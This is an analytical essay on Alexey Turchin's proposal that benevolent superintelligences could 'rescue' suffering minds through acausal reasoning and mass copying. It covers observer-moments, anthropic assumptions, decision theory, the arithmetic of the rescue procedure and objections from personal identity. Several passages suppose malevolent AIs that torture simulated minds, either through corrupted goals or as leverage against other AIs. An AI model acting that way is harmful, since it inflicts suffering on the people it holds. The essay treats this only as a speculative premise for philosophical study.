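# Rescuing minds by copying them: acausal trade and conflict between benevolent and malevolent superintelligences

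## What are observer-moments and acausal reasoning?

In *Back to the Future*, Alexey Turchin proposes that a benevolent superintelligence (an AI that is far more capable than any human and wants minds to fare well) could rescue suffering people it can never reach. It would create many copies of each sufferer as they would be a moment later, but without the pain, and the sufferer could then expect to continue as one of the copies. A malevolent superintelligence could use the same method to draw happy minds into pain, and Turchin calls the resulting contest an acausal war.

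The people Turchin wants to rescue include everyone who ever died in agony and the victims of hostile AIs in parts of the universe that no signal from Earth will reach. His proposal draws on anthropics and decision theory. Anthropics studies what observers may conclude from finding themselves in one situation rather than another, and cosmologists need it to test theories of a very large universe. Decision theory studies which option a rational agent should choose, including when agents can predict or duplicate one another's reasoning.

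### Observer-moments and self-locating uncertainty

An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one mind's experience, counted as a separate unit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, using the example of a man with amnesia who can't remember how long he has been anywhere. The man spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2, and then dies. At any point he should think he is twice as likely to be in Room 1 as in Room 2, because twice as many of his observer-moments occur there. The moments can last five seconds or five minutes, as long as they are all the same length. Bostrom suggests measuring that length by the amount of experience rather than clock time, so a mind running on a faster computer would have more moments per second.

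A life is then a chain of observer-moments, which Turchin takes to be linked by memory. A later moment is the successor of an earlier one if it remembers the earlier one as what came just before. This definition allows a moment to have more than one successor, and allows a successor to occur in a different place, body or universe.

Once a mind has several copies, it can know everything about the world and still not know which copy it is. The physicist Lev Vaidman, in *Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2025), discusses a simple case from the philosopher David Albert. Captain Kirk steps into a faulty transporter, and two Kirks arrive on the planet below, one in blue and one in green, both with their eyes shut. Each Kirk knows exactly what happened but not whether he is the one in blue. This is called self-locating uncertainty. Turchin calls it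 indexical uncertainty, after words such as "I" and "here" that refer to different things depending on who says them. Philosophers often describe it using what *Against Self-Location* (2024) calls a centred world, a complete possible world with a place, time or observer marked within it; Kirk is uncertain only about which observer is marked.

In Turchin's own example, someone makes 100 copies of a person and puts each in a box. The boxes look the same from inside, but 99 are red on the outside and one is green. Turchin says each copy should be 99 per cent confident of being in a red box.

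This answer relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if one were randomly drawn from all the observers in one's reference class, the group of observers among whom one counts oneself. Bostrom defends the rule in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* with a dungeon of 100 prisoners, 90 of them in cells that are blue outside and ten in cells that are red. If all the prisoners assign a 90 per cent probability to being in a blue cell, no bookmaker can offer them a set of bets on which they are sure to lose money as a group. If they all chose any other probability, a bookmaker could. SSA does not specify who belongs in the reference class.

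Under the rival rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's existence alone is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Bostrom, who named both rules, presents SIA as an addition to SSA and rejects SIA. The two rules give the same answers in the boxes and dungeon examples, where the number of observers is fixed, but different answers in Bostrom's "incubator" example. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one man, who has a black beard. On heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white one. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the set-up.

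A man sits in the dark, knowing that there are two men if a fair coin landed heads and only one if it landed tails. By SSA alone, the probability of tails is 1/2, because the coin is fair and he has learned nothing that bears on it. With SIA it is 1/3, because there are twice as many men on heads. When the light comes on, he sees that his beard is black, which was certain on tails and had an even chance on heads. The probability of tails therefore rises to 2/3 by SSA and to 1/2 with SIA. Turchin builds on SSA and sees no conflict with SIA in the case of the rescue.

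The people in the boxes are asking where they are now, and Turchin applies the same arithmetic to what happens to a person next. If several copies of a person are about to come into being, the person's chance of becoming a given kind of copy equals that kind's share of the total. An agent who makes enough copies in one place could therefore change where the person should expect to be, even if the person started somewhere else.

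### Copies that can never meet

Copies of people would arise by chance in a large enough universe. In *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark (2007) assumes that space is infinite and that matter fills it fairly evenly, with random differences from region to region. A region the size of the observable universe has a finite number of possible arrangements, so an infinite space has to repeat itself. Tegmark's rough count is 2^(10^115) arrangements, based on 10^115 positions that each either hold a proton or do not. He estimates that the nearest exact copy of any given reader is about 10^(10^29) metres away, which is a 1 followed by 10^29 zeros. The farthest objects that telescopes can see are about 4 × 10^26 metres away.

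If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as it does now, no message could ever cross such a gap between the two copies, because the space would stretch faster than light could travel through it.

*Anthropic Bias* reaches a similar conclusion using black holes instead of planets and ancestors. Black holes emit particles at random, so the particles from one have a tiny but nonzero chance of forming a human brain in any given state. If there are infinitely many black holes, every possible human experience occurs somewhere.

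The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics offers another source of copies. According to Vaidman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised 2026), its adherents hold that every possible outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in its own world. A person today therefore has one past but many futures, and the people living those futures all remember being the same person. To bring two such worlds back into contact, an experimenter would have to undo a measurement completely, down to the workings of the detector, which Vaidman considers far beyond any technology in sight. Turchin assumes that everything possible exists, which is a stronger assumption than either infinite space or many worlds.

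With copies scattered in this way, counting them may no longer be enough, and they may need to be weighted. The measure of an observer-moment is the weight it gets in calculating how likely one is to find oneself in it. If all copies have the same measure, counting is enough. In the many-worlds interpretation, however, each world has its own weight, which physicists calculate by squaring the size of that world's term in the quantum state of the universe. Suppose an experiment leads to one world with weight 1/3 and another with weight 2/3. Vaidman postulates that an experimenter who has not yet looked at the result should regard the second as twice as likely. The world with less weight would look just as bright and solid to the experimenter.

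Turchin calculates the total measure of a mind's copies in a world by multiplying their number by the world's weight. Ten copies in a world of weight 0.01 have a total measure of 0.1, while a single copy in a world of weight 0.5 has five times as much. Turchin also allows that measure might depend on what a mind runs on or how much energy it uses, and leaves the details for a superintelligence to work out.

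A universe this large could also contain very bad outcomes. An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Turchin is concerned with s-risks from malevolent AIs, which have the suffering of minds as a goal or use it as a means. Such an AI might arise by mistake, for example if someone replaced a plus sign with a minus in the goals of an AI that was supposed to be kind. Or an AI with different aims might torture people to extract concessions from AIs that care about them. Turchin thinks malevolent AIs would be very rare, but if everything possible exists, then they exist somewhere, and their victims include copies of everyone now alive.

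### Acausal reasoning

A benevolent AI cannot send help to those victims or exchange messages with other benevolent AIs that might share the work. Any dealings it has with them must be acausal, a term for reasoning or dealings between agents that cannot affect or signal to each other. The standard way to explain this is with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player faces an exact copy of herself.

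Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set it up as follows. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must choose to cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in exactly the same way. The payoffs are these:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent gets nothing, twin gets $1,001,000 |
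| **Agent defects** | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. The agent's choice has no effect on what happens in the other room, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting whether her twin cooperates or defects. So she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things are. If she learned that she was going to cooperate, she could infer that her twin would too, and that she would receive $1,000,000. If she learned that she was going to defect, she could infer that she would receive only $1,000. She therefore cooperates. The twin's choice does not have to be certain to match hers. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better news as long as the chance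 of a match is above 50.05 per cent.

Standard EDT treats all correlations alike, which can lead to odd advice. Yudkowsky and Soares recall an old example, an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a certain lesion makes people both love smoking and develop cancer. A follower of EDT gives up cigarettes because wanting to smoke and doing so would be evidence of having the lesion, whereas a follower of CDT smokes because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

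Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before she learned her situation, rather than evaluating each act separately. In Turchin's admittedly simplified account, an agent with many copies considers what would happen overall if all of them followed a given strategy, instead of how likely she is to be a particular copy. The twins each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so both cooperate.

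*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing a policy instead of an act does not by itself produce cooperation, because the agent's policy does not physically cause her twin's. For cooperation to follow, she must also regard the two policies as results of the same reasoning, so that her conclusion settles both. Yudkowsky and Soares make this idea central to their functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT.

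EDT and UDT agree about the twins, but they differ if one player sees the other's move. Suppose a coin toss decides which twin goes first, and the second sees the first's move before choosing. If the first has cooperated, then under EDT the second defects and takes the extra $1,000, because her choice is no longer evidence about what her twin did. Under UDT, she follows the policy she would have wanted before the coin toss. Cooperating whether she goes first or second guarantees her $1,000,000. Cooperating when first and defecting when second gives her an even chance of nothing or $1,001,000, an average of $500,500. She therefore cooperates, although she can see that defecting would now pay more.

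In the original dilemma, where neither player sees anything, no signal or force passes between the rooms under any of the three theories, so the agent does not make her twin cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, so a person who reads one display can be confident about the other, although neither calculator affects the other. If an experimenter secretly replaced the twin with a coin toss, the agent would notice no difference in her own room, but she could infer nothing about the other room from her own choice.

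This reasoning works at any distance, so the rooms could be so far apart that light will never travel between them. The reasoning does depend on how alike the players are. Acausal trade is the harder case in which the agents have different goals, and each serves the other's goals because it expects the other to do the same.

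## How is a benevolent AI supposed to rescue a mind in pain?

Turchin writes that he once heard screams from a burning flat, where a girl died behind barred windows, and asks what anyone could still do for her. His answer relies on successor moments, which are experiences that continue an earlier one. They need only the right memories and can occur anywhere, even centuries later. A future AI could therefore simulate a moment in which someone remembers being on fire a second ago and finds that the pain has gone. Turchin says the person in the fire should expect relief if the AI runs a thousand such moments and the fire itself leads to only one in which the burning continues.

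He calls this method the "salvation algorithm"; a more neutral name is the rescue procedure. He has published two versions, which use the same notation. S(t) is a moment at which an observer S is in intense pain, and S(t+1) is the next moment if the pain continues. S'(t+1) is a next moment in which the pain has stopped or greatly eased.

### The first version: copying the pain

Turchin first described the procedure in 2018, and set it out in a forum post called *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*. He numbered the steps from 10 to 80, like the lines of an old BASIC program, and the last line is "Repeat". In substance they are these:

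1. A malevolent AI holds S in a simulation, where S(t) is in agony.
2. A benevolent AI, somewhere out of reach, creates 1,000 exact copies of S(t), agony included.
3. There are now 1,001 identical moments, and none of them can tell which one it is. By the self-sampling assumption, each should give a probability of 1000/1001, or about 0.999, to being one of the benevolent AI's copies.
4. The benevolent AI gives each of its copies a next moment with less pain, and then a separate life that gets happier and happier.
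5. It merges some of these lives to save computing power.
6. The malevolent AI creates S(t+1), in which the pain continues, and the benevolent AI starts again from that moment.

This is the example of the red and green boxes with agony added. Its drawback is that in step 2 the benevolent AI creates a thousand more moments of agony for every one that the malevolent AI creates. The post concedes that this multiplies suffering by 1,000 on a purely utilitarian count. Turchin's first defence was that very short pain should count for less, because anyone can bear a tenth of a second of it.

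A commenter on the post replied that a tenth of a second of pain is about a tenth as bad as a second of it, and that there is no reason to discount it further. Expecting pain to end soon may help people cope with an injury, but the copies can't have that comfort because a copy of S(t) has to expect whatever S(t) expects. Another commenter saw no difference between this kind of rescue and torturing people at random.

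The benevolent AI also cannot know who is suffering in places it cannot observe, so it would have to copy every possible sufferer. Turchin accepts in the later paper that this leads to a paradox, because the benevolent AI would create every possible victim of a malevolent AI, in agony, in order to save them, even if no malevolent AI existed. He says his peers were right to reject this version. He also considers treating exact copies as a single moral object, so that extra copies of the same agony would add nothing bad, but he is still somewhat uneasy.

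### The revised version: copying only the relief

In the revised procedure, the benevolent AI starts by creating 1,000 versions of S'(t+1), which remember the pain but are no longer in it, and makes no copies of S(t). Turchin's example is a woman who is dying of cancer at midnight. One second later, an AI creates 1,000 copies of her and tells them that they are cured. As before, each rescue copy goes on to a happy life, and if the malevolent AI produces another painful moment, the benevolent AI produces another 1,000 relieved successors to that one.

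The revision changes what the sufferer is uncertain about. In the first version, a mind in agony does not know which of 1,001 identical minds it is. In the revised version there is only one S(t), in the malevolent AI's simulation, so if she knew all the facts she would know where she was and could be uncertain only about what happens next. Turchin therefore has to extend the arithmetic of the boxes, which covers where a person is now, to what happens to her next. Bostrom's argument about the prisoners in the dungeon does not cover this, because each prisoner is unsure which cell he is already in.

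The revision doesn't remove all the extra pain either. Turchin expects ordinary human pain to stop at once, but a malevolent AI might devise much worse kinds. He has these fade quickly over several moments, so that the experiences still form a consistent chain belonging to one person. The benevolent AI would therefore still create painful moments, although milder ones than in the first version. The memory of the agony could also be traumatic, so Turchin adds a stage to soften it.

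### Making a successor for an unknown mind

To make S'(t+1), an AI needs to know what S was like, but it has no records of a person in another universe and few of someone who died in the Middle Ages. Turchin's *You Only Live Twice*, a companion paper on resurrecting the dead by computer, starts from a 2006 thought experiment by Paul Almond. A technician loses the file that holds someone's brain scan and fills a new file with random ones and zeros from a quantum device. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, every possible file appears in some world, including the lost one.

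In any one world, however, Turchin puts the chance of getting the right mind at 1 in 2^(10^15). Nearly all the other files would be gibberish or damaged minds, and many of those minds would be suffering. He therefore proposes starting with a general model of the human mind and randomising only what varies between people. A critic called MakoYass objected that this would still produce people who could never have lived, with memories that contradict one another and skills they never practised. Turchin's answer is to simulate whole life histories and use random choices only to fill gaps in the record.

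This answer causes trouble for the revised rescue, which was meant to avoid simulating the agony. An AI that simulates a life up to that moment, to get the memories right, would normally simulate the agony too. Turchin proposes switching off the simulated person's experience above a certain level of pain and estimating what the pain would have done to the mind. He grants that this makes the copy less accurate, since an exact copy would have to go through all the suffering again. He would make up some of the lost accuracy by random choice. If no record shows whether a man paid for a dental implant after a night of toothache, the AI can skip the night and pick an answer at random, and AIs in other worlds will pick the other one. It is harder to see how an AI could skip hours of torture this way, because the rescue copy has to remember them.

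### The arithmetic

Suppose the benevolent AI makes n rescue copies for each painful moment, the malevolent AI makes one painful successor, and all of them have equal measure. By Turchin's reasoning, the chance of relief at the next step is n/(n+1). With n = 1,000 this is about 0.999. (The paper prints "0.999%", which would be less than one chance in a hundred; the forum post has the right figure.)

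If the benevolent AI does the same at every step and never loses a mind it has rescued, the chance of still being in pain after k steps is 1/(n+1) multiplied by itself k times, or (n+1)^-k. The expected number of further painful moments is the sum of these chances over all future steps:

1/(n+1) + 1/(n+1)^2 + 1/(n+1)^3 + … = 1/n

The sum is finite even if the malevolent AI never stops.

| Rescue copies per painful moment | Chance of relief at the next step | Chance of still being in pain after ten steps | Expected further painful moments |
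|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.909 | about 1 in 26 billion | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | about 1 in 10^30 | 0.001 |

Turchin uses the case of a single copy to argue that the AI does not need to make many. His figure of 1 in 1,024 comes from multiplying ten halves together, but counting the minds gives a different answer. After ten steps with one rescue copy each, there are ten rescued minds and one still in pain, so a mind drawn at random has a 1 in 11 chance of being the one in pain. Counting would give 1 in 1,024 only if there were 1,023 rescued minds, and to reach that number the AI would, at every step, also have to copy every mind it had already rescued.

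Turchin's figure therefore assumes that a person's chances are divided anew at each step among the successors of that one moment, however many minds exist in total. This is hard to reconcile with his premise that measure depends on the number of copies. With 1,000 copies per step, the chance of remaining in pain is small whether it is calculated this way or by a head count of all the minds, but the two results differ enormously. After ten steps, the head count gives 1 in 10,001.

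If copies differ in measure, n must be the ratio of relieved to painful measure rather than the number of copies. If a quantum world has a thousandth of the weight of the victim's world, a thousand rescue copies there would together count as one copy, and the chance of relief would be only a half.

Turchin also uses measure to explain why an AI should create more successors whose pain is relieved if everything possible exists and every sufferer therefore has such successors already. For every cancer patient, for example, there is some world in which a doctor is about to announce a cure. Turchin argues that such worlds make up too small a share of the total for the patient to expect to find herself in one, and that the AI's task is to increase that share.

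The procedure does not remove any painful moment. Suppose a malevolent AI tortures one mind for 600 moments, and benevolent AIs make 1,000 rescue copies for each moment. This creates 600,000 rescued lives, but the 600 moments of torture still happen, and each is just as painful as it would be without the rescue. Turchin told commenters on *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* that a friendly AI "can't decrease the number of suffering moments". He argued that it can provide an immediate way out of each one. That is an improvement only if people's prospects matter as well as the moments themselves. Turchin has a separate idea for stopping the pain itself, which is to send a self-replicating nanobot back in time through a wormhole, so that its descendants could live hidden in people's brains and switch off unbearable suffering.

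### The premises

If everything possible exists, there are rescuers as well as victims, and other AIs somewhere are carrying out every part of the rescue. The job is also as large as possible, because every possible person needs rescuing at every moment of her life.

The next premise is that superintelligence is possible. Only a superintelligence could do so much computing or keep up torture on this scale. Turchin thinks only benevolent and malevolent ones matter here. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone for their atoms, but it would have no reason to hurt them first, except as a bargaining tactic.

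The procedure also requires that a copy be as good as the original, so that the experience of a relieved copy in another universe really is the sufferer's next experience. Turchin argues that anyone afraid of being resurrected and tortured has already accepted this. If a copy were not the original, no malevolent AI could bring back the dead to torment them, and death would be a reliable escape. This is a fair reply to someone who fears for herself after death, but it does not help with other victims. People who burned to death in the past suffered whether or not copies are originals, and so would a mind that a malevolent AI created from nothing to torture. If copies are not originals, the procedure does nothing for these victims.

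For victims in the past, the premise that measure follows the number of copies needs a further assumption, because they had biological brains and their rescue copies would be digital. Turchin assumes that a digital mind has the same measure and quality of experience as a biological one. In *You Only Live Twice*, however, Turchin suggests that measure is proportional to the energy a computer uses to simulate a mind. If so, a thousand copies running on very efficient hardware could together have less measure than one human brain.

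For the rescue to work, malevolent AIs must also be rare, and the forum post assumes that benevolent ones have a million times more computing power in total. As evidence, Turchin points out that most people are not in agony now. He reasons that if today's observers are typical, 99 per cent of all observers cannot be in hell, but he admits that this does little to rule out 50 per cent.

Finding oneself outside hell is only weak evidence that few observers are in it. A randomly chosen observer would have an even chance of being outside if half of all observers were in hell, and would almost certainly be outside if only one in a million were. Being outside therefore favours the second hypothesis by a factor of only two, which does little to support an advantage of a million to one. The AIs must also all know that malevolent ones are rare, because each has to predict what others it can never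 contact will do.

Turchin also assumes that the self-sampling assumption is sound, and that pain is worse when it lasts and can't be escaped. He needs the second assumption because the rescue doesn't change how intense each painful moment is, only what is likely to follow it. He suggests that a sufferer who allows for doubts about the philosophy should give the procedure a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working. He says many cancer treatments have worse odds, but he gives no calculation for his range.

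### Reducing the cost

At a thousand full lives for each painful moment, someone who burns for ten minutes would need 600,000 lives, assuming one observer-moment per second. One universe could not supply enough computing power for all possible sufferers, so Turchin proposes that many benevolent AIs divide the work at random. He also suggests several ways to reduce it.

Turchin would rescue people only from unbearable pain, which he defines as pain so intense, long and apparently endless that a person would rationally choose suicide. Being on fire qualifies, but childbirth and one night of toothache do not. Because the definition includes how long the sufferer expects the pain to last, someone confident of rescue in the next second might no longer meet it. Turchin thinks most sufferers would have no idea that rescue was coming.

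The AI could also space out the rescues. If a person can bear a certain pain for two seconds, the AI only needs to make successors for every other moment, which reduces the 600,000 lives to 300,000. But with 1,000 copies per rescue, someone whose next moment the AI skips should expect about one more moment of pain, instead of a thousandth of one.

A third way to save computation is to merge the rescued minds once they are out of pain, so that one computation replaces many. Turchin compares this with a puzzle that Yudkowsky published in 2009 as the "anthropic trilemma", in which someone tries to win a lottery by arranging for many copies of himself to exist if he wins, and merging them again afterwards. If this worked, he could make himself expect to win without changing the draw. Turchin admits that his rescue needs the same "anthropic magic". Merging also brings back the problem of how to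 count minds. If 1,000 rescued minds become one, then by head count there is one mind in paradise and one in hell. The earlier 1,000 copies then improve the sufferer's prospects only if those prospects were settled when she split and merging does not undo them.

### Before the pain and after death

Turchin also considers acting a moment earlier, on S(t-1), before the pain begins. If a benevolent AI makes 1,000 happy successors of that moment, the person has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of going on to S(t), where the agony starts. These copies don't need to remember any agony, so the AI doesn't have to find a way to give them that memory without simulating the pain. But the method works only at the start of the pain, because once someone has been suffering for an hour, the previous moment is painful too. Turchin therefore thinks it is better for keeping people from falling into hell than for getting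 them out. An AI would also have to apply it to a great many painless moments, since any of them might be the last before the pain.

He also claims that curing past suffering and resurrecting the dead are the same procedure. In both, the AI makes a successor to one moment of a person's life, either a moment of agony or her last moment. Every possible person suffers somewhere and dies somewhere, so an AI that tried to rescue everyone would make many of the same minds as one that tried to resurrect everyone.

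Rescuing a tortured person requires more successors than resurrecting a dead one. A dead person has hardly any successors, apart from those in unlikely worlds where she survived, so one new successor may be enough. A tortured person gets another painful successor at every step, and the benevolent AI has to create enough successors to outnumber the painful ones. Turchin replies that repeated resurrection does this automatically. If the AI makes one copy every second, the person's chance of still being the original halves each time, as in the earlier calculation, and falls to 1 in 1,024 after ten seconds. This holds only if the malevolent AI doesn't respond by making more painful copies of its own.

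## Is the rescued copy the same person as the sufferer?

The rescue works only if a mind that an AI makes in one universe continues the mind of a woman burning in another. She has no effect on the AI, which would have made the same mind if she had never lived. Most philosophers of personal identity would conclude that the copy is someone else, because they think a person's earlier states must cause her later ones in some way.

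### What makes a later mind the same person

Turchin writes his condition for successor moments as memory(O2) = O1, meaning that the later moment, O2, remembers the earlier one, O1. He thinks this is close to how people keep track of who they are in daily life. The condition doesn't involve bodies or brains, and it doesn't require O1 to have influenced O2. Turchin calls such a theory "copy-friendly" because only the similarity between moments counts.

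On a physical view, by contrast, a person lasts as long as her body or living organism does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* illustrates this with a brain transplant. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another head, she would stay behind with an empty skull, and the person who woke up would be the other patient with a new brain. A simulated copy in a distant computer has no part of her body, so on this view it isn't her.

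Psychological-continuity views are more popular. On these views, a person goes where her beliefs, memories and preferences go. Memory alone can't define this continuity, because people in dreamless sleep remember nothing and still exist. On a better, causal definition, a future being is psychologically connected with a woman today if its mental states are what they are largely because of hers. It is psychologically continuous with her if a chain of such connections links the two.

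Philosophers disagree about which causes are sufficient. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy from new matter. Some people think Parfit would wake up on Mars, while others think he would die and only a copy of him would wake up.

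Loew's *Boltzmannian Immortality* distinguishes three psychological views that differ over such cases. On the narrow view, a person survives only if their psychology continues in much the way it does in ordinary life, so the traveller dies. On the wide view, any reliable cause of that continuity is enough, and a radio signal can be reliable. On the widest view, any cause is enough, reliable or not. Steuwer's *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (2020) reports that Parfit accepted any cause.

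In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) compares the teletransporter with copies that already exist in distant parts of the universe. The only difference he finds is that nobody has to send any data, and he argues that anyone willing to travel by teletransporter should also accept survival through distant copies. But on the wide and widest views, that difference decides whether the person survives, because the man on Mars got Parfit's memories from the signal, whereas the distant copy would have had them anyway.

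A few philosophers drop the requirement of a cause, a position called psychological sequentialism. Loew quotes one defender, Scott Campbell, who allows an "incredible coincidence" to replace the cause. Brueckner and Buford (2013), in *Against Psychological Sequentialism*, object that Campbell gives up even the widest causal requirement. Yi (2018), in a paper with the same title, calls the view unpopular.

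Even this view does not clearly cover Turchin's rescue. Yi's definition requires the two mental states to be close together in time, but copies of people who burned to death in the Middle Ages would be made centuries later. Campbell's coincidence also has to produce exactly what the missing cause would have produced. The fire would have produced another moment of burning, but the rescue copy is free of pain. A defender could reply that an anaesthetic would have produced relief, so the copy matches what some possible cause would have done. But if any possible cause counts, the condition excludes very little, since a skilled enough brain surgeon could have turned the woman into almost anyone.

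### Could there be a hidden causal link?

Loew argues that even duplicates formed by chance can have the right causes. If the universe lasts forever, random motions of particles will almost certainly produce an exact duplicate of a dead man in the distant future. Suppose he saw a white light just before he died, and the duplicate seems to remember it. Loew counts the experience as a cause of the apparent memory if the memory would not have occurred without it.

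The argument assumes deterministic laws, under which any change to the present changes the physical state of the world at every later time. If the man had not seen the light, the particles would therefore have been arranged slightly differently billions of years later. A duplicate forms only from an extremely precise arrangement, which almost any difference would spoil, so without the light there would almost certainly have been no such duplicate. This makes the man's experience of the light one of the duplicate's causes. By the same reasoning, the position of a cup on his desk was also a cause. Loew accepts this, because the widest view requires only that the man's psychology be among the causes.

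This could help people who suffered on Earth, since any AI that humans build will come after them and its exact state may depend on what they went through. But Turchin's AI would fill the gaps in its records with quantum randomness, and Loew says the argument becomes more complicated if the laws are not deterministic. The argument does not help victims in regions that cannot affect the AI, because the AI's computers will be in the same state whatever those victims feel.

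### One sufferer, two successors

Even with the right cause, a person can have more than one successor. Philosophers call this fission. In the standard example, surgeons put each half of a woman's brain into a different empty head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the two resulting people Lefty and Righty. Each is psychologically continuous with her, and either would count as her if the other did not exist. But she can't be identical to both, because Lefty and Righty are two people.

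The rescue creates the same problem if a copy can be the same person as the original without a causal link to her. A woman in agony then has one successor who is still in agony and at least one who feels relief, and each has an equally good claim to be her. What happens to her depends on which theory of personal identity is correct.

On a physical view she is the one who is still burning. (In the brain operation she would be neither Lefty nor Righty, since her organism stays behind.)

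Many defenders of psychological continuity add a rule against branching, so that a person survives only if she has exactly one successor. Under this rule, a benevolent AI that makes a relieved copy of a sufferer kills her and rescues no one. The person who suffers in the next moment is new, although she remembers the previous moment. If everything possible exists, every moment already has many successors, so the rule would mean that nobody lasts longer than a moment.

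The philosopher David Lewis avoided this result by holding that two people were there all along, sharing one body until the operation, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On his view, if an AI makes 1,000 rescue copies, 1,001 people share the moment of agony. A thousand of them then find relief, and one keeps suffering. The copying doesn't help the one who remains, and without it the other thousand would not have been there to suffer.

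*Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* shows how odd it is to count people this way. Six friends are about to share a pie when one of them announces that doctors will split him into 100 people next week. If 100 people are already sitting in his chair, and the friends want the most happiness for the most people, they should give him the whole pie. If we count the same way in the rescue, 1,001 people suffer the painful moment instead of one.

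Parfit (1993) responds by giving up the idea that people should care about identity. He argues that a person can be identical to only one future person, but that what matters in survival need not be limited to one. A woman who knew that surgeons were going to transplant one half of her brain would have no evident reason to want the other half destroyed, even if saving both meant that neither survivor was strictly her. She has reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with her.

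Parfit's view suits the rescue better than the other theories do, since it doesn't require the relieved copy to be identical to the sufferer. But the sufferer has the same relation to the successor who is still suffering, so she has as much reason to fear for that one as to be glad for the other. The view also requires a causal connection, though a very weak one, so it doesn't by itself support rescue through copies that have no such connection to her.

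Under Turchin's memory criterion, the relieved mind and the burning mind can both be the woman's successors without contradiction, because one moment can have two next moments, just as one mother can have two daughters. The criterion doesn't make the two minds the same person as each other, and it doesn't settle how likely she is to find herself as either one.

### Remembering a pain that never happened

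Suppose an AI fills a file with random bits and happens to produce a working mind that seems to remember being on fire a second ago. Nobody in its universe was ever in that fire. Turchin's criterion depends on whether this counts as remembering.

In the ordinary sense of the word, people can remember only their own experiences. To tell whether the new mind really remembers the fire, we would already need to know whether it is the person who was in the fire, which is what the memory criterion was supposed to establish. Philosophers raised this objection to memory theories in the 18th century. The usual response is to replace memory with "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. But a quasi-memory has to be caused by the earlier experience, and the random mind's apparent memory of the fire was caused only by the random bits.

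The most influential account of memory also implies that the random mind has a false belief about its own past. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory*, trace this account to the philosophers Martin and Deutscher, who argued some fifty years earlier that remembering requires a causal connection to the original experience, sustained by a trace in the rememberer. Michaelian and Robins ask whether it is time to move past this theory.

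Turchin could say that seeming to remember is enough if the memory is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which someone erases the memories of a man called Charlie and replaces them with accurate memories of the life of the long-dead Guy Fawkes. If those memories run up to Fawkes's last moment, then by Turchin's criterion Charlie's next experience is Fawkes's next experience, even though Charlie keeps the same brain and body. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be Fawkes brought back to life or just Charlie with new memories.

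It is also unclear what a random mind's memories would be about. *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)*, a forum post on brains that form by chance, gives the example of a brain that forms in space in the same physical state as the brain of someone thinking about Barack Obama. Nothing connects the random brain to Obama, so it is hard to see how its beliefs could be about him.

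Loew gives two replies to this kind of objection. The first is that some of what a mental state represents may depend only on what is inside the head. The second is that a duplicate can inherit its subject matter through a long and unlikely chain of causes, as a person today might form a belief about Ramses after finding a vase on which a slave carved a complaint about him. If no chain of causes connects the victim to the AI, only the first reply is available. It is most plausible for the feeling of pain and less plausible for the thought "I was in that flat", which is about a particular place.

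If everything possible exists, someone somewhere did burn in exactly the way the copy seems to remember. The copy's picture of the fire is then accurate, but only by luck, and that is not remembering. A novelist who happened to describe a real stranger's house fire in every detail would not be remembering it. The copy also matches countless sufferers rather than one in particular, because in a universe that large many people burned in exactly the same way. Turchin can accept this, since he regards exactly similar moments as equally good starting points for the copy. O1 in his formula then stands for a kind of experience, and the copy continues everyone who has had it.

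The copy would have reason to doubt its own past. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) considers people whose study of cosmology makes them confident that they are brains formed by chance. They should then think that their apparent evidence was also randomly generated and that their confidence was unwarranted. A rescue copy, however, has an AI to inform it. In Turchin's example, the AI tells a dying woman that she is cured. An honest AI would also have to tell her that it assembled her a moment ago and has never had any contact with the woman whose illness she remembers.

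The criterion can also be too strict. Suppose a hospital patient in severe pain receives a drug that stops new memories from forming. A second later she doesn't remember the pain, so under the criterion this moment doesn't succeed the painful one, even though she has the same brain. For similar cases, Turchin's *Forever and Again* distinguishes two kinds of identity, a chain of memories and a chain of connected observer-moments. He expects the two to coincide again, as they do when someone wakes from a bizarre dream and recalls who she is. But if moments can belong to one person without memory, something else has to connect them. In the patient's case the obvious candidate is her brain, which a rescue copy doesn't share.

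### "A completely different person"

A commenter on *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* wrote that, during intense suffering, knowing that other people had once been just the same and were now very happy would be no comfort. Such a person "feels like a completely different person to me". The commenter cared about the continuation of one particular brain, and would rather have someone completely happy than someone who had to suffer to be more similar.

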